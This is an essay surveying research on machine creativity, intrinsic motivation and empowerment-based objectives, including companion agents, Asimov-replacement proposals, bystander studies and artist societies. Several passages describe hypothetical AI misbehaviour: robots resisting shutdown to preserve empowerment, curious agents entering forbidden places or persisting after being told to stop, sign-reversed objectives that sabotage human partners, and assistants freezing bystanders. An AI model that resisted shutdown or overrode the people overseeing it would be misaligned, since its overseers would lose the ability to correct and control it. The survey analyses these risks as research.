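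A robot that senses magnetic fields might arrange scrap iron around its charging station to find its way back in the dark. The arrangement would be new and help the robot survive, and another robot of the same type might value it highly, but a person would probably see junk. People make the opposite mistake with a program like The Painting Fool when they admire its portraits and attribute intentions to it that it lacks. Guckelsberger and colleagues recommend judging an agent's creativity from the agent's own perspective, perhaps by examining its internal workings. They leave open whether this would be enough, or whether people can never know what it is like to be such a system.

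The same distance makes oversight difficult for anyone who wants to align the agent with human values, because people who cannot recognise what it values will have trouble noticing when its values conflict with theirs. Guckelsberger and colleagues cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that human-like cognition requires a human-like body, which suggests that giving the agent such a body might reduce the distance. This would not guarantee shared morals, though, since the forger and the archivist have the same kind of body and still disagree about the scientist's letter.

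### The conflict with alignment

Goal ownership requires that an agent's goals not come simply from its designers, while most approaches to alignment try to make an agent's goals match what people want. An agent's own goals can match what people want, but the enactive account gives no assurance that they will. On that account, human welfare matters to an agent only where it affects the agent's own continuation. Such an agent would have a reason to refuse to forge the scientist's letter if people would dismantle the agent for forgery, but not if nobody would find out.

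Shutdown is the clearest case of conflict. A robot that has been switched off has no influence over anything by Guckelsberger and Salge's measure, regardless of its battery charge, and they treat this as a kind of death. They write that a robot that maintained its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down." They mean this to illustrate their theory, not to warn, but an operator would want to know about it before building such a robot.

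Curiosity is less threatening than self-preservation, but nothing in it discourages harm. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, reward does not depend on what a sensation means, so a robot would find the crash of a breaking vase as rewarding as a chime if both were equally surprising. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a robot following only its intrinsic motivations might search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. They want designers to give the robot "desires" that correspond to people's purposes and guide its exploration. This would make the robot more useful but reduce the independence that Guckelsberger and colleagues want.

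*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) also warns that a purely curious AI might explore unethical domains because they are new, and calls for including human values in a system's intrinsic motivations. Kindness would not be intrinsic in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense, because a program cannot be kind without knowing what its sensations mean for someone else. Nor would it automatically be the agent's own in the enactive sense, since a designer would have put it there.

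Ryan and Deci's account suggests how the conflict between ownership and alignment might ease. An agent that could accept a human value as its own, as the child does with honesty, would have both. But it could also reject the value, and nobody has shown how to build an agent that would reliably accept it. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect social life to matter for an agent's survival, which might give it reasons to cooperate, but only as long as it needed the others.

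### Curiosity as a condition of creativity

Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, agrees that a creator needs motives of its own but focuses on curiosity, the motivation to gain knowledge, understanding or something similar. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One, working on commission, follows a plan from a library book exactly and has no interest in learning anything. The other starts with a vague idea, makes changes as she works, and wants to see what she can build. Brainard considers only the second carpenter creative.

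The argument starts from the philosopher Berys Gaut's principle that someone who is being creative cannot know in advance exactly what they will make and how. Creating therefore involves discovering something. Brainard also holds that creativity requires agency, and thinks it would be very surprising if the creator's agency had nothing to do with the discovery. She concludes that the creator must be acting partly to discover, that is, out of curiosity.

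That last step is weaker than the rest. The example of the two carpenters does not fully support it, because one both follows a plan and is bored, while the other both improvises and is curious. A third carpenter might improvise a brilliant dollhouse only because the client would pay extra for an original design. She would learn something without having set out to, and many people would still call her creative.

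Brainard argues that AI lacks curiosity. A language model reflects the preferences of its programmers and of the people whose writing it learned from, but she argues that these preferences "do not matter to the model" and that it pursues nothing until someone tells it to. She had ChatGPT write a sonnet in praise of cheese, and observes that the poem does not show that ChatGPT loves cheese. She also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences. That statement is poor evidence, since a company can train a chatbot to say that or the opposite.

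Brainard, writing in the summer of 2023, limited her conclusion to the models of the time. Some of her evidence is now out of date, including a finding that GPT-4 could not work through intermediate steps or criticise its own answers unprompted. Agents now routinely do both. Her point about motive has held up better. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) compares a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes about what he is trying to do. Developers have added memory, planning and tools to current agents, but these additions don't show that the goal matters to the agent.

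Brainard's condition and the enactive one also differ on which agents count as creative. Brainard's curious carpenter is creative whether or not dollhouses help the carpenter survive. Guckelsberger and colleagues count a cell that finds a new way to escape heat as creative, but Brainard would ask whether the cell wanted to find anything out.

### Creativity without ownership

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reject the requirement of conscious intention. Its defenders often cite Gaut's example of someone who knocks over some paints, which happen to form a beautiful picture. Nobody would call that person creative, and this is usually explained by the fact that they didn't intend the picture. Pearson and colleagues argue instead that the person lacks a creative ability, since knocking over more paints would probably just make a mess. They consider a system creative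 if its organisation lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. They count both a stated intention and a record of success as good evidence of this ability. They would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it couldn't explain any of them.

They also found that the phrase "creative AI" had become more common in books and news reports. This is weak support, as they partly acknowledge, because people who deny that creative AI exists also use the phrase. The black box is a stronger argument, because anyone who denies that it is creative must say what is missing from its work.

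On this view, an AI system can be creative without having goals of its own, so its designers do not have to choose between creativity and control. But creativity does not guarantee good behaviour. Pearson and colleagues note that people also call the design of torture devices creative. A program that reliably produced superb forged letters would have creative ability, but someone would still have to decide what it may do with them.

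Franceschelli and Musolesi can accept both views because they separate creativity in the product ("functionalist") from creativity in the process and the producer ("ontological"). They recommend pursuing more of the functionalist kind. They think the curiosity rewards that researchers already use in training could help by pushing an agent to try several ways of solving a problem. They are more worried about an agent that picked tasks because it enjoyed them. It might choose useless ones, or stray so far from what people asked that it escaped human control. They have no experiment to support this, and no existing system they could test, but the risk follows directly from what they mean by authentic motivation, because an agent that enjoys a task for its own sake has a reason to continue after people want it to stop.

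The quality of AI output is becoming harder to dispute. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that the language model GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified, and that another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. They class this as extrapolation from known cases, not as the change of style that Boden considered the deepest kind of creativity. But a new formula with a proof is both original and effective, so a critic who denies that the model was creative at all has to base the objection mainly on the model's motives.

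Psychologists could try their free-choice test on such a system by leaving it running with its tools and no request, then seeing whether it returned to physics. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a model trained on the writings of curious people might act curious without wanting to know anything.

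## Protecting other agents' freedom of action

Guckelsberger and Salge use empowerment to describe an agent's concern for itself, but they and others have also proposed that an agent should consider the empowerment of those around it. Such an agent might help people without needing a list of their values, because it would protect their ability to act on whatever values they hold.

### Measuring options in bits

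Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated an agent's body as a communication channel: the agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its senses once the world has responded. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that could get through it:

E(s) = max I(S′; A), taken over all p(a)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's action, S′ is what the agent perceives afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. I(S′; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the perception provides about the action. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), the uncertainty about the perception minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

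Suppose a painting program offers eight colours, and each leaves a visibly different mark. With no noise, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so the painter has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the screen made the colours look alike in pairs, the painter could tell only four outcomes apart and would have 2 bits. Noise can also reduce the capacity to 2 bits. If the program applied either the chosen colour or the next one on the colour wheel, with equal chance, one bit of uncertainty would remain. If the program ignored the painter and picked colours at random, the painter's empowerment would be 0, even though all eight colours would still appear.

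To look further ahead, researchers use sequences of n actions and what the agent perceives at the end. This is n-step empowerment.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent on a cliff. It may prefer a place where it could jump, but it won't jump if the fall would break it, because a broken agent has no influence. If it might slip over the edge, it will keep a little further back. This caution doesn't require a separately programmed penalty for death.

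### Coupling one agent to another

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, extended the idea to several agents in 2016. In coupled empowerment maximisation, an agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its own empowerment and on that of others. For an agent supporting one partner, the score of an action a is

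score(a) = α · E_partner(a) + (1 − α) · E_own(a)

where each E is the expected empowerment after the action, and α is the weight on the partner. To calculate the score, the agent first estimates what its partner might perceive after the action and how much empowerment the partner would have in each case. It then goes through everything the partner could do next, estimates where this would leave the agent itself, and averages the results by their probability.

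For example, action A might leave the partner with 3 bits and the agent with 1, while action B leaves the partner with 1 bit and the agent with 4:

| Action | Partner | Agent | Score, α = 0.7 | Score, α = 0.3 | Score, α = 0.7 with the partner's sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| B | 1 bit | 4 bits | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

With a weight of 0.7 on the partner, A scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 and wins, but with a weight of 0.3, B wins. The choice changes at a weight of 0.6, and the theory does not determine whether a considerate agent's weight should be above or below that threshold.

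In the last column, the designer puts a minus sign in front of the partner's term. The agent then gains by reducing its partner's options, so it chooses B even with the higher weight. In the general formula, every other agent has its own weight and sign, while the agent's own empowerment always counts positively.

Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted both signs because creative partners also challenge each other. A painting teacher who makes students work with one technique restricts them temporarily so that they can master it. The paper calls this positive antagonism, and calls it negative when the restriction is permanent and amounts to sabotage. But an agent may not know how long a useful restriction should last, so the paper suggests minimising the human partner's empowerment as a shortcut. The same formula would then describe both the teacher and the saboteur, who could differ only in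 their weights or in a later change of sign.

The paper predicts how the principle might change three existing systems, but contains no experiment. Drawing Apprentice, a program that takes turns with a person to add lines to a drawing, could challenge its partner by offering only thick brushes, or by showing the canvas in grey so the person has to practise painting without colour. Shimon, a marimba-playing robot, could support a pianist by playing a tune that leaves many possible replies. In Curious Whispers, a group of music-making robots, a hostile robot could play noise so the others couldn't tell each other's tunes apart.

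Guckelsberger and colleagues also point out that their measure covers only what an agent can do. Creative people narrow their options by taste as well, but by this measure a poet who would never use a cliché has as many options as one who would. The paper leaves these "soft constraints" of taste to future work.

### A companion in a dungeon

The principle was first tested in a computer game. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a computer-controlled companion for a player in a simple dungeon of rooms and corridors. The companion had three duties: to keep the player able to continue, to support the player without getting in the way, and to preserve itself so that it could go on helping. The researchers looked for signs of these duties in the companion's behaviour rather than programming them directly.

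The player, the companion and the enemies take turns to move one step, shoot or do nothing. The enemies always chase or shoot at the nearest character who isn't an enemy. The companion scores each of its actions by

score = 0.5 · E_player + 0.3 · E_transfer + 0.2 · E_companion

and looks two steps ahead when it calculates empowerment. The middle term, transfer empowerment, is the influence that the companion's actions could have on what the player perceives. It keeps the companion where it can be of use, which need not be nearby. A character that operates doors might help most from a distant control room. The researchers found the weights by experimentation.

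In the first scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion killed the enemy. It did so whenever its weight on the player was positive, even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion. With a weight of zero, it had no reason to intervene.

But the original formula protected the player only if the companion looked ahead by more steps than the player had health points. In most games, a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero. A shot that left the player alive therefore did not reduce the player's empowerment, and the companion ignored it. The researchers then made actions less reliable as health falls. At half health, a character's action has only a 0.5 chance of working, and otherwise the character stays idle. With this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

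The second scenario tested whether the companion would follow the player through a narrow corridor, where it had few possible moves. If it had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of the room. The transfer term made it follow the player, but only at a weight of at least 0.3, which was the value the researchers chose.

Another failure appeared when the researchers checked whether the companion got in the player's way. It stood diagonally from the player, as they had hoped, but it also tended to flee from the player's line of fire, because it assumed that all of the player's possible actions, including shooting it, were equally likely. The researchers then added what they called trust, which makes the companion leave out of its predictions any player action that would probably reduce the companion's own empowerment to zero.

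Guckelsberger and colleagues consider the health change a convenience for a companion that cannot look far ahead, but some form of trust strictly necessary for support. This qualifies the claim that helpful behaviour emerges from the formula, because part of that behaviour came from an assumption the designers supplied, that the person means well.

In the last scenario, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion escaped, then killed the player's attacker, and then dealt with its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

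The researchers gave only qualitative descriptions of what happened in scenarios they had designed, and did not measure whether players did better with the companion or enjoyed its company. They thought a commercial game might need a separate list of forbidden behaviours, because the companion could act in ways its designers did not expect.

Later work supports the hostile version better than the helpful one. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean*, a 2018 follow-up that was also qualitative, reversed the sign on the player's empowerment to create enemies that reduce it while increasing their own. A master's thesis advised by Guckelsberger, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, recorded 39,240 games on 120 maps, in which a planning program played alongside characters with different weights. The hostile character lowered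 the program's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. One plausible reason is that removing a player's options usually hurts whatever the goal is, while an extra option helps only if it leads towards the goal.

### Empowerment instead of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a guide for robots that live and work among people. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws. Such rules require the robot to understand words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers and judges argue about. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) described empowerment as a bottom-up alternative to defining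 ethical behaviour from the top down.

Salge and Polani replace each law with a quantity the robot tries to increase. The person's empowerment replaces the law against harm, because injury, confinement and death all reduce what a person can do. The robot's own empowerment replaces the law of self-protection. For obedience, they use transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, which is the influence the person's actions could have on what the robot perceives.

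In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot has a reason to go there. This is true only when the person is close enough to get past the laser, because from further away the robot's position doesn't affect what the person can do. Nobody had to specify that people dislike lasers or that this person wanted to cross the room.

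The substitute for obedience works less directly. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, which gives the person a great deal of influence over it. A person could learn how such a robot responds and direct it with gestures. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is still far from following a spoken order.

In the dungeon game, the formula rewarded the companion's influence over the player. Salge and Polani usually prefer to reward the person's influence over the robot, because control over something that two agents share is limited, and a robot should have no incentive to take that control away from the person.

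The two goals can still conflict within the same robot. Salge and Polani simulated a safety mechanism that switches the robot off when a person comes too close. Just outside the shutdown distance, the person has more influence over the robot because a single step can stop it, and the robot's own empowerment falls for the same reason. One goal therefore draws the robot towards a position where someone can switch it off, while the other pushes it away, and the robot's behaviour depends on how the two are weighted.

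Daniel Polani's group and its collaborators had also tried part of the approach on a physical robot that followed a person around a room with obstacles. The robot kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage that would have restricted its movement. But its designers had programmed it to follow the person, and they considered only the robot's own empowerment. Salge and Polani present their three measures as rules of thumb, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

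### Options, wishes and weights

The proposal resembles value alignment because people usually need some freedom of action to pursue anything they value. A robot that keeps a corridor clear helps a nurse, a burglar and a child looking for a toilet, even if it does not know who is coming. But having more options does not always give people what they want. Someone trying to give up alcohol may ask a robot to lock the drinks cabinet, but a robot that maximised the person's immediate options would leave it open.

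Salge and Polani see a similar problem in law. Environmental rules restrict what people may do now in order to prevent damage later, and a robot would have to look very far ahead to recognise the benefit. Salge and Polani therefore think the method best suits short interactions in which the robot should avoid getting in the way.

The forged letter shows another gap in the empowerment measure. A historian who believes the scientist's confession can still search archives, write and publish, and each of these actions has its own visible result. The historian's empowerment may therefore not fall, and the robot would have no reason to avoid the deception. The measure does better with the family in occupied France, whose false papers would let them travel, work and buy food. An agent coupled to the family would forge the papers, but one coupled to the soldiers at the checkpoint might refuse, because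 the papers weaken the soldiers' control over who gets through.

Designers also introduce values when they choose which senses to model. Salge and Polani explain that an agent whose model includes only position will pursue only mobility, and that the way a robot models a person's senses affects which of the person's abilities it protects. If a robot represents a pianist only by her location, it will keep her path to the piano clear but do nothing about broken strings. To protect her ability to make music, the designer has to include what she hears in the robot's model. A designer who avoids writing a list of values may therefore still have to decide which perceptions matter.

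Choosing the weights is similarly difficult. Salge and Polani argue that a strict ranking like Asimov's would not work, because some action would nearly always increase the person's empowerment slightly, so the robot would never get to its other aims. They also ask whether a robot should let all the peaceful robots on earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. They suggest that maximising human empowerment over a long enough period might make the other two terms, and therefore the weights, unnecessary, since people with working, responsive robots can do more. This is a conjecture, and it depends on long-term predictions, which are the hardest to make.

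The amount of computation also grows quickly as the companion looks more steps ahead. A character in the dungeon game has six possible actions: four moves, shooting and doing nothing. Two steps give 36 sequences, five give 7,776 and ten give about 60 million, before the companion considers anyone else's actions. Computation also grows exponentially with the number of agents the companion takes into account. Researchers reduce the work by sampling some of the sequences, assuming simple kinds of noise, or training neural networks to estimate the answer. These methods make larger problems manageable, but they only estimate the measure and don't show whether it is the right one to use.

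### A programming assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this computation in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a study with people. They wanted to improve programming assistants that start with a helpful suggestion but then write too much, leaving the programmer to fix the assistants' wrong guesses. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence when typing something predictable, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

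They used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was, and trained the assistant on the longest one that satisfied

−log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η

For example, if η is 4, the continuation must have a probability above 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose the next four words of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The first three together have a probability of about 0.50, which is high enough. Adding the fourth reduces it to about 0.05, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

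Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version that wrote at most 20 tokens at a time, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version. People accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant. They rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few participants that result could easily have been due to chance.

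This is better evidence of help than the dungeon scenarios, because real users compared the assistant with an alternative, but it is weaker evidence about empowerment. The method estimates how unpredictable the programmer's next words are, which under certain assumptions gives only an upper limit on how much influence those words have. An arbitrary variable name may be hard to predict but make no difference to the program, and a predictable line may delete a database. The study also used only short competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues leave ordinary programming to future work.

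They also warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent. They consider their method safe from this because it concerns only the human's empowerment. The warning does apply to coupled empowerment maximisation, which always includes the agent's own empowerment, with a weight of 0.2 in the companion's case. A weak character in a small dungeon can't do much with that motive, but a capable agent with internet access might.

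*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how to estimate a language-model agent's influence from written records of what it did and what followed. The paper proposes the estimate as a measure of capability, but operators might also use it to notice when an assistant is gaining more control than its task requires.

### When bystanders lose out

The programming study involved one user at a time, but assistants often work where other people are present. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Neither kind took the bystander's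 interests into account.

They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less, with 100 layouts for each level of ability:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
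| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused these losses in different ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander in place did so repeatedly whenever the user was near.

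Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so the middling percentages don't show how badly bystanders fared. The contrast in the last row is much more informative. Both kinds of assistant had the same layouts, so the difference came from their training. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which left less reason to freeze anyone. If Yang and colleagues are right, the bystander was safer because of this modelling assumption, not because the assistant gave the bystander's freedom any weight.

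One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights on another 110 layouts, in which the characters had to collect a key before reaching their goals. An assistant that considered only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. An assistant that considered both increased it in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers say that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each could do.

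### Sharing power between people

Adding people's empowerment together also lets a large gain for one person outweigh the ruin of another. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure that limits such trades. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection with achieving goals, so they base their measure on goals instead.

A goal, for them, is any set of states of the world that a person might want. C(g) is roughly the probability that the person would reach goal g, reduced if it would take a long time. The person's power is

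power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

with the sum taken over all possible goals. Someone who can certainly reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone with only an even chance of reaching each of the four has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over gambles.

To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the least powerful the most influence. In its simplest version,

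total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power)

with the sum taken over people. If a user and a bystander have 3 bits each, the total is 2. If the assistant raises the user to 5 bits and lowers the bystander to 1, the plain sum is still 6, but this total falls to 0.91. Even unlimited power for the user would raise it only to 1. No benefit to the user could therefore make up for what the bystander lost.

The AI's own power does not appear in the objective. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to protect itself only because it is useful to people, and argue that it would also follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), cautiously concluded that such an objective might be safer than having an AI maximise utility directly. The work is theoretical so far. Heitzig and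 Potham derive the formulas from stated principles, apply them to simplified situations, and leave large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion paper.

The system needs a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have, but it doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. Heitzig and Potham consider this easier than working from people's values, which they think would require the AI to understand much more about what things mean. The drawback is that a person's power depends only on how many goals the person can reach and how reliably, regardless of which goals they are.

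Because goals are states of the world, this measure can at least detect the effects of the forged letter. Once the letter is in the archive, it is harder for historians to reach a state in which every document there is genuine, and easier for the forger to reach one in which a convincing fake has fooled everybody. The measure counts both goals equally. The system would oppose the forgery if it reduced the historians' ability to reach goals more than it increased the forger's, or if the historians had less power to begin with, but not because deceiving them was wrong.

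## Standards that form in societies of creative agents

A measure of people's power can limit what an agent does to others, but the agent also needs a standard for judging its own work. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued in 1988 that no individual sets such a standard alone, because a work's value depends on how other people receive it. Researchers have since used this idea to build societies of artificial artists and critics, partly to see what patterns of taste appear when the agents respond to each other.

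### The field theory of creativity

Linkola summarises the theory in terms of a domain, individuals and a field. The domain is the works and knowledge that a culture has kept, such as published physics or the jazz repertoire. An individual learns from the domain and produces a variation on it. The field is everyone whose judgement affects what stays in the domain, including critics, teachers, collectors, editors and often other creators. Scientific journals make this selection openly through peer review, while graffiti artists do it informally by leaving admired pieces alone and painting over the rest.

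For Csikszentmihalyi, creativity lies in the interaction between all of these. A couplet that only its author has read may be new and good by the author's standards, but it has not changed poetry. The theory also implies that an unchanged work can gain or lose value when the field's opinion of it changes.

Linkola and Anna Kantosalo added the field to Wiggins's framework with a function, Π, that combines the rules of individual agents:

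Π(S_t) = {R_S, T_S, E_S}

S_t is the society at time t. The outputs of Π are the artefacts that the society as a whole considers valid (R_S), can reach (T_S) and values (E_S). Suppose three agents score a picture 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. The picture passes a majority vote but fails if any one agent can veto it. The society's standard therefore depends on its decision rule as well as its members' tastes. The framework leaves the choice of Π open.

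Linkola and colleagues had already tested some decision rules on agents that drew spirographs, the looping patterns a pen makes when one toothed wheel rolls around another. In each round, the agents voted for the most novel drawing. Allowing vetoes raised the average novelty of the accepted drawings, but agents that used the veto too aggressively had to work harder to produce the same number of accepted drawings. Making agents hold back their own weaker work also raised average novelty, and it greatly reduced the number of drawings each agent had to assess.

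In *Computational Social Creativity*, Saunders and Bown compare such simulations to thought experiments, because they can show that a mechanism is able to produce a social pattern but not that it does so among people.

### Curious agents and their cliques

In 2001, Rob Saunders and John Gero built the Digital Clockwork Muse, an influential early society of creative agents. Its agents breed abstract pictures, and each agent judges pictures by how new they are to it.

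The early systems measured novelty with a self-organising map, a neural network that stores a grid of typical examples. When an agent sees a picture, the map finds the closest stored example, and the distance between the two is the picture's novelty. The map then shifts slightly towards the new picture, so similar pictures will seem less novel next time. Agents that have seen different pictures can therefore disagree about how novel the same picture is.

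The agents don't simply prefer the most novel picture. They use the Wundt curve, named after the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, on which interest rises with novelty up to a point and then falls. A picture much like the last hundred is boring, and one unlike anything the agent has seen is too strange to enjoy. One way to compute such a curve is to subtract one S-shaped curve from another:

interest(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(n − a))) − 1 / (1 + e^(−20(n − b)))

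Here n is the novelty, from 0 to 1. The first term is the pleasure of novelty, which sets in around a, and the second is the discomfort of strangeness, which sets in around b. The 20 makes both curves fairly steep. For an agent with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, a picture with a novelty of 0.1 has an interest of 0.02, one at 0.5 has 0.96, and one at 0.9 has 0.02. An agent with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 prefers stranger pictures, and its interest peaks at a novelty of 0.7.

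Unlike Franceschelli's creativity score, the curve doesn't favour gibberish, because gibberish would be too novel to interest most agents. But the curve has no term for quality, so a dull picture with the right amount of novelty scores as high as a beautiful one.

When an agent makes a picture that interests it enough, it sends the picture to other agents. Each recipient judges the picture by its own experience. A recipient that finds the picture interesting sends credit back to the maker, which reinforces that kind of work. The recipient may also add the picture to the shared domain for other agents to build on.

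Saunders and Gero found that agents formed cliques, rewarding each other's work and ignoring everyone else's. The cliques formed because agents preferred different degrees of novelty. Agents that like modest changes produce pictures that other cautious agents enjoy but more adventurous agents find boring. No rule required the agents to form groups. An agent inside a clique receives steady credit, but that credit doesn't reflect how outsiders see its work.

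Later work casts some doubt on how robust the cliques are. The early societies had only 10 to 20 agents, and researchers had to set up the starting conditions carefully. In *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems*, Motz (2025) tried populations of 20 to 500 to see whether cliques would form without such help. Motz measured modularity, which is how much more the agents connect within their groups than chance would predict, and required a value above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps. Modularity peaked at about 0.35 early in the simulations, then fell below 0.1 and stayed there. With 100 agents, a diagram of the network appeared to show four clusters, but the modularity measure did not confirm them.

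Lasting cliques may have failed to form partly because Motz's agents sent their pictures to others at random, so they could not favour those that had rewarded them before. People can usually do this by choosing their friends, galleries and journals. The experiment shows that differences in taste alone do not guarantee lasting cliques, but it doesn't rule them out where agents choose their audience.

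### Robots that trade tunes

*Curious Whispers* (Saunders, Gemeinboeck and colleagues, 2010) moved the idea from pictures on a computer to a group of mobile robots that make music. *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction with Embodied Creative Systems* (Saunders, Chee and Gemeinboeck, 2013) describes the second version, in which each robot has a speaker, microphones and a movable plastic hood. Each robot listens to the others' songs, and if it values one, it tries to compose a variation. It rehearses with its hood closed so that it can hear its own attempts through the same microphones it uses to hear the others. It then performs whatever it finds interesting.

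Visitors could take part with a three-button synthesiser. If a robot found a visitor's song interesting, it adopted the song and might pass it on, so a visitor could introduce part of a well-known tune into the robots' shared repertoire.

Six people tried this. All of them began with one robot, and most spent their two to four minutes trying to teach it a simple song, though one person copied the robot instead. Two then played alone with three robots at once, and the other four did so in pairs. The two who played alone found it hard to tell which robot they were influencing and noticed that the robots would go on developing songs without them. When a participant in a pair asked to be handed a robot, the other answered, "No, they have to go to you on their own." One pair worked out that the robots responded only to songs of exactly eight notes.

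The study was small and informal, and it measured how people understood the robots, not whether the robots' taste came closer to the people's. But it shows that a person can enter such a society as a fellow musician without authority over it. The robots learned songs they found interesting but changed them, and they ignored songs of the wrong length, however good.

Saunders and colleagues also quote Jeff Schneider, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wondered whether there would one day be "machine art for machines, and humans don't even understand what they are doing". The robots' eight-note songs are simple enough for people to understand, but the robots already had an audience that didn't need to include people.

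### Creative autonomy

The robots could compose without people, but a sceptic could still say that their taste belonged to the engineers who built them. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, argued that a program needs contact with others to become independent, rather than isolation to ensure that nobody else can take credit for its choices. Human artists also develop their own styles by responding to praise, criticism and other people's work.

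Jennings defines creative autonomy by three conditions:

- Autonomous evaluation: the system can decide how much it likes a work without asking anyone while it decides. It may ask for opinions at other times and remember them.
- Autonomous change: the system starts and guides changes to its own standards. Events may prompt a change, but nobody tells the system when to change or whether the new standards are acceptable.
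- Non-randomness: the evaluations and changes are not purely random. Otherwise, a program that tossed coins would meet the other conditions.

A program with fixed criteria can easily meet the condition on evaluation. Autonomous change is the hard part, and Jennings sketches a system that might achieve it. Agent i stores what it knows about standards as

E_i = ⟨E_i·, E_i1, …, E_ii, …, E_iN⟩

E_i· describes what a typical critic likes, and each numbered entry describes how a particular critic differs from that. E_ii holds the agent's own standards and is empty at first. While it is empty, the agent forms opinions by combining those of the critics it knows, giving more weight to the ones it likes, a preference Jennings calls "affinity". The agent might at first have affinity for critics who are nearby, similar or popular, and this affinity might grow with familiarity or when a critic praises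 the agent's work.

The system also has a form of pride. It remembers its greatest successes and does not let its average rating of them fall far. Jennings compares this to a novice whose confidence depends on one piece that a mentor admired. A novice who later loses respect for the mentor must either accept that the piece was not so good or find their own reason for liking it.

A weighted average, which is simpler than anything Jennings requires, shows how this could work. Suppose an agent designs a chair that critic A scores 0.9 and critic B scores 0.4, and the agent's affinities for them are 0.8 and 0.2. Its own opinion of the chair is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and it remembers the chair with pride. If its affinities later reverse, the same calculation gives 0.50. The agent must record the critics' opinions accurately, so it can't raise B's score. It can protect its pride by adding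 a rule to E_ii, perhaps that curved backs are good, which gives it a standard that came from neither critic.

Jennings suggests two other ways this could happen. An agent that has to explain its opinion may give a neat but inaccurate reason, as people often do, and then apply that reason to later works. An agent may also try to stay reasonably close to the views of several critics it admires, experimenting until it finds a position that suits it.

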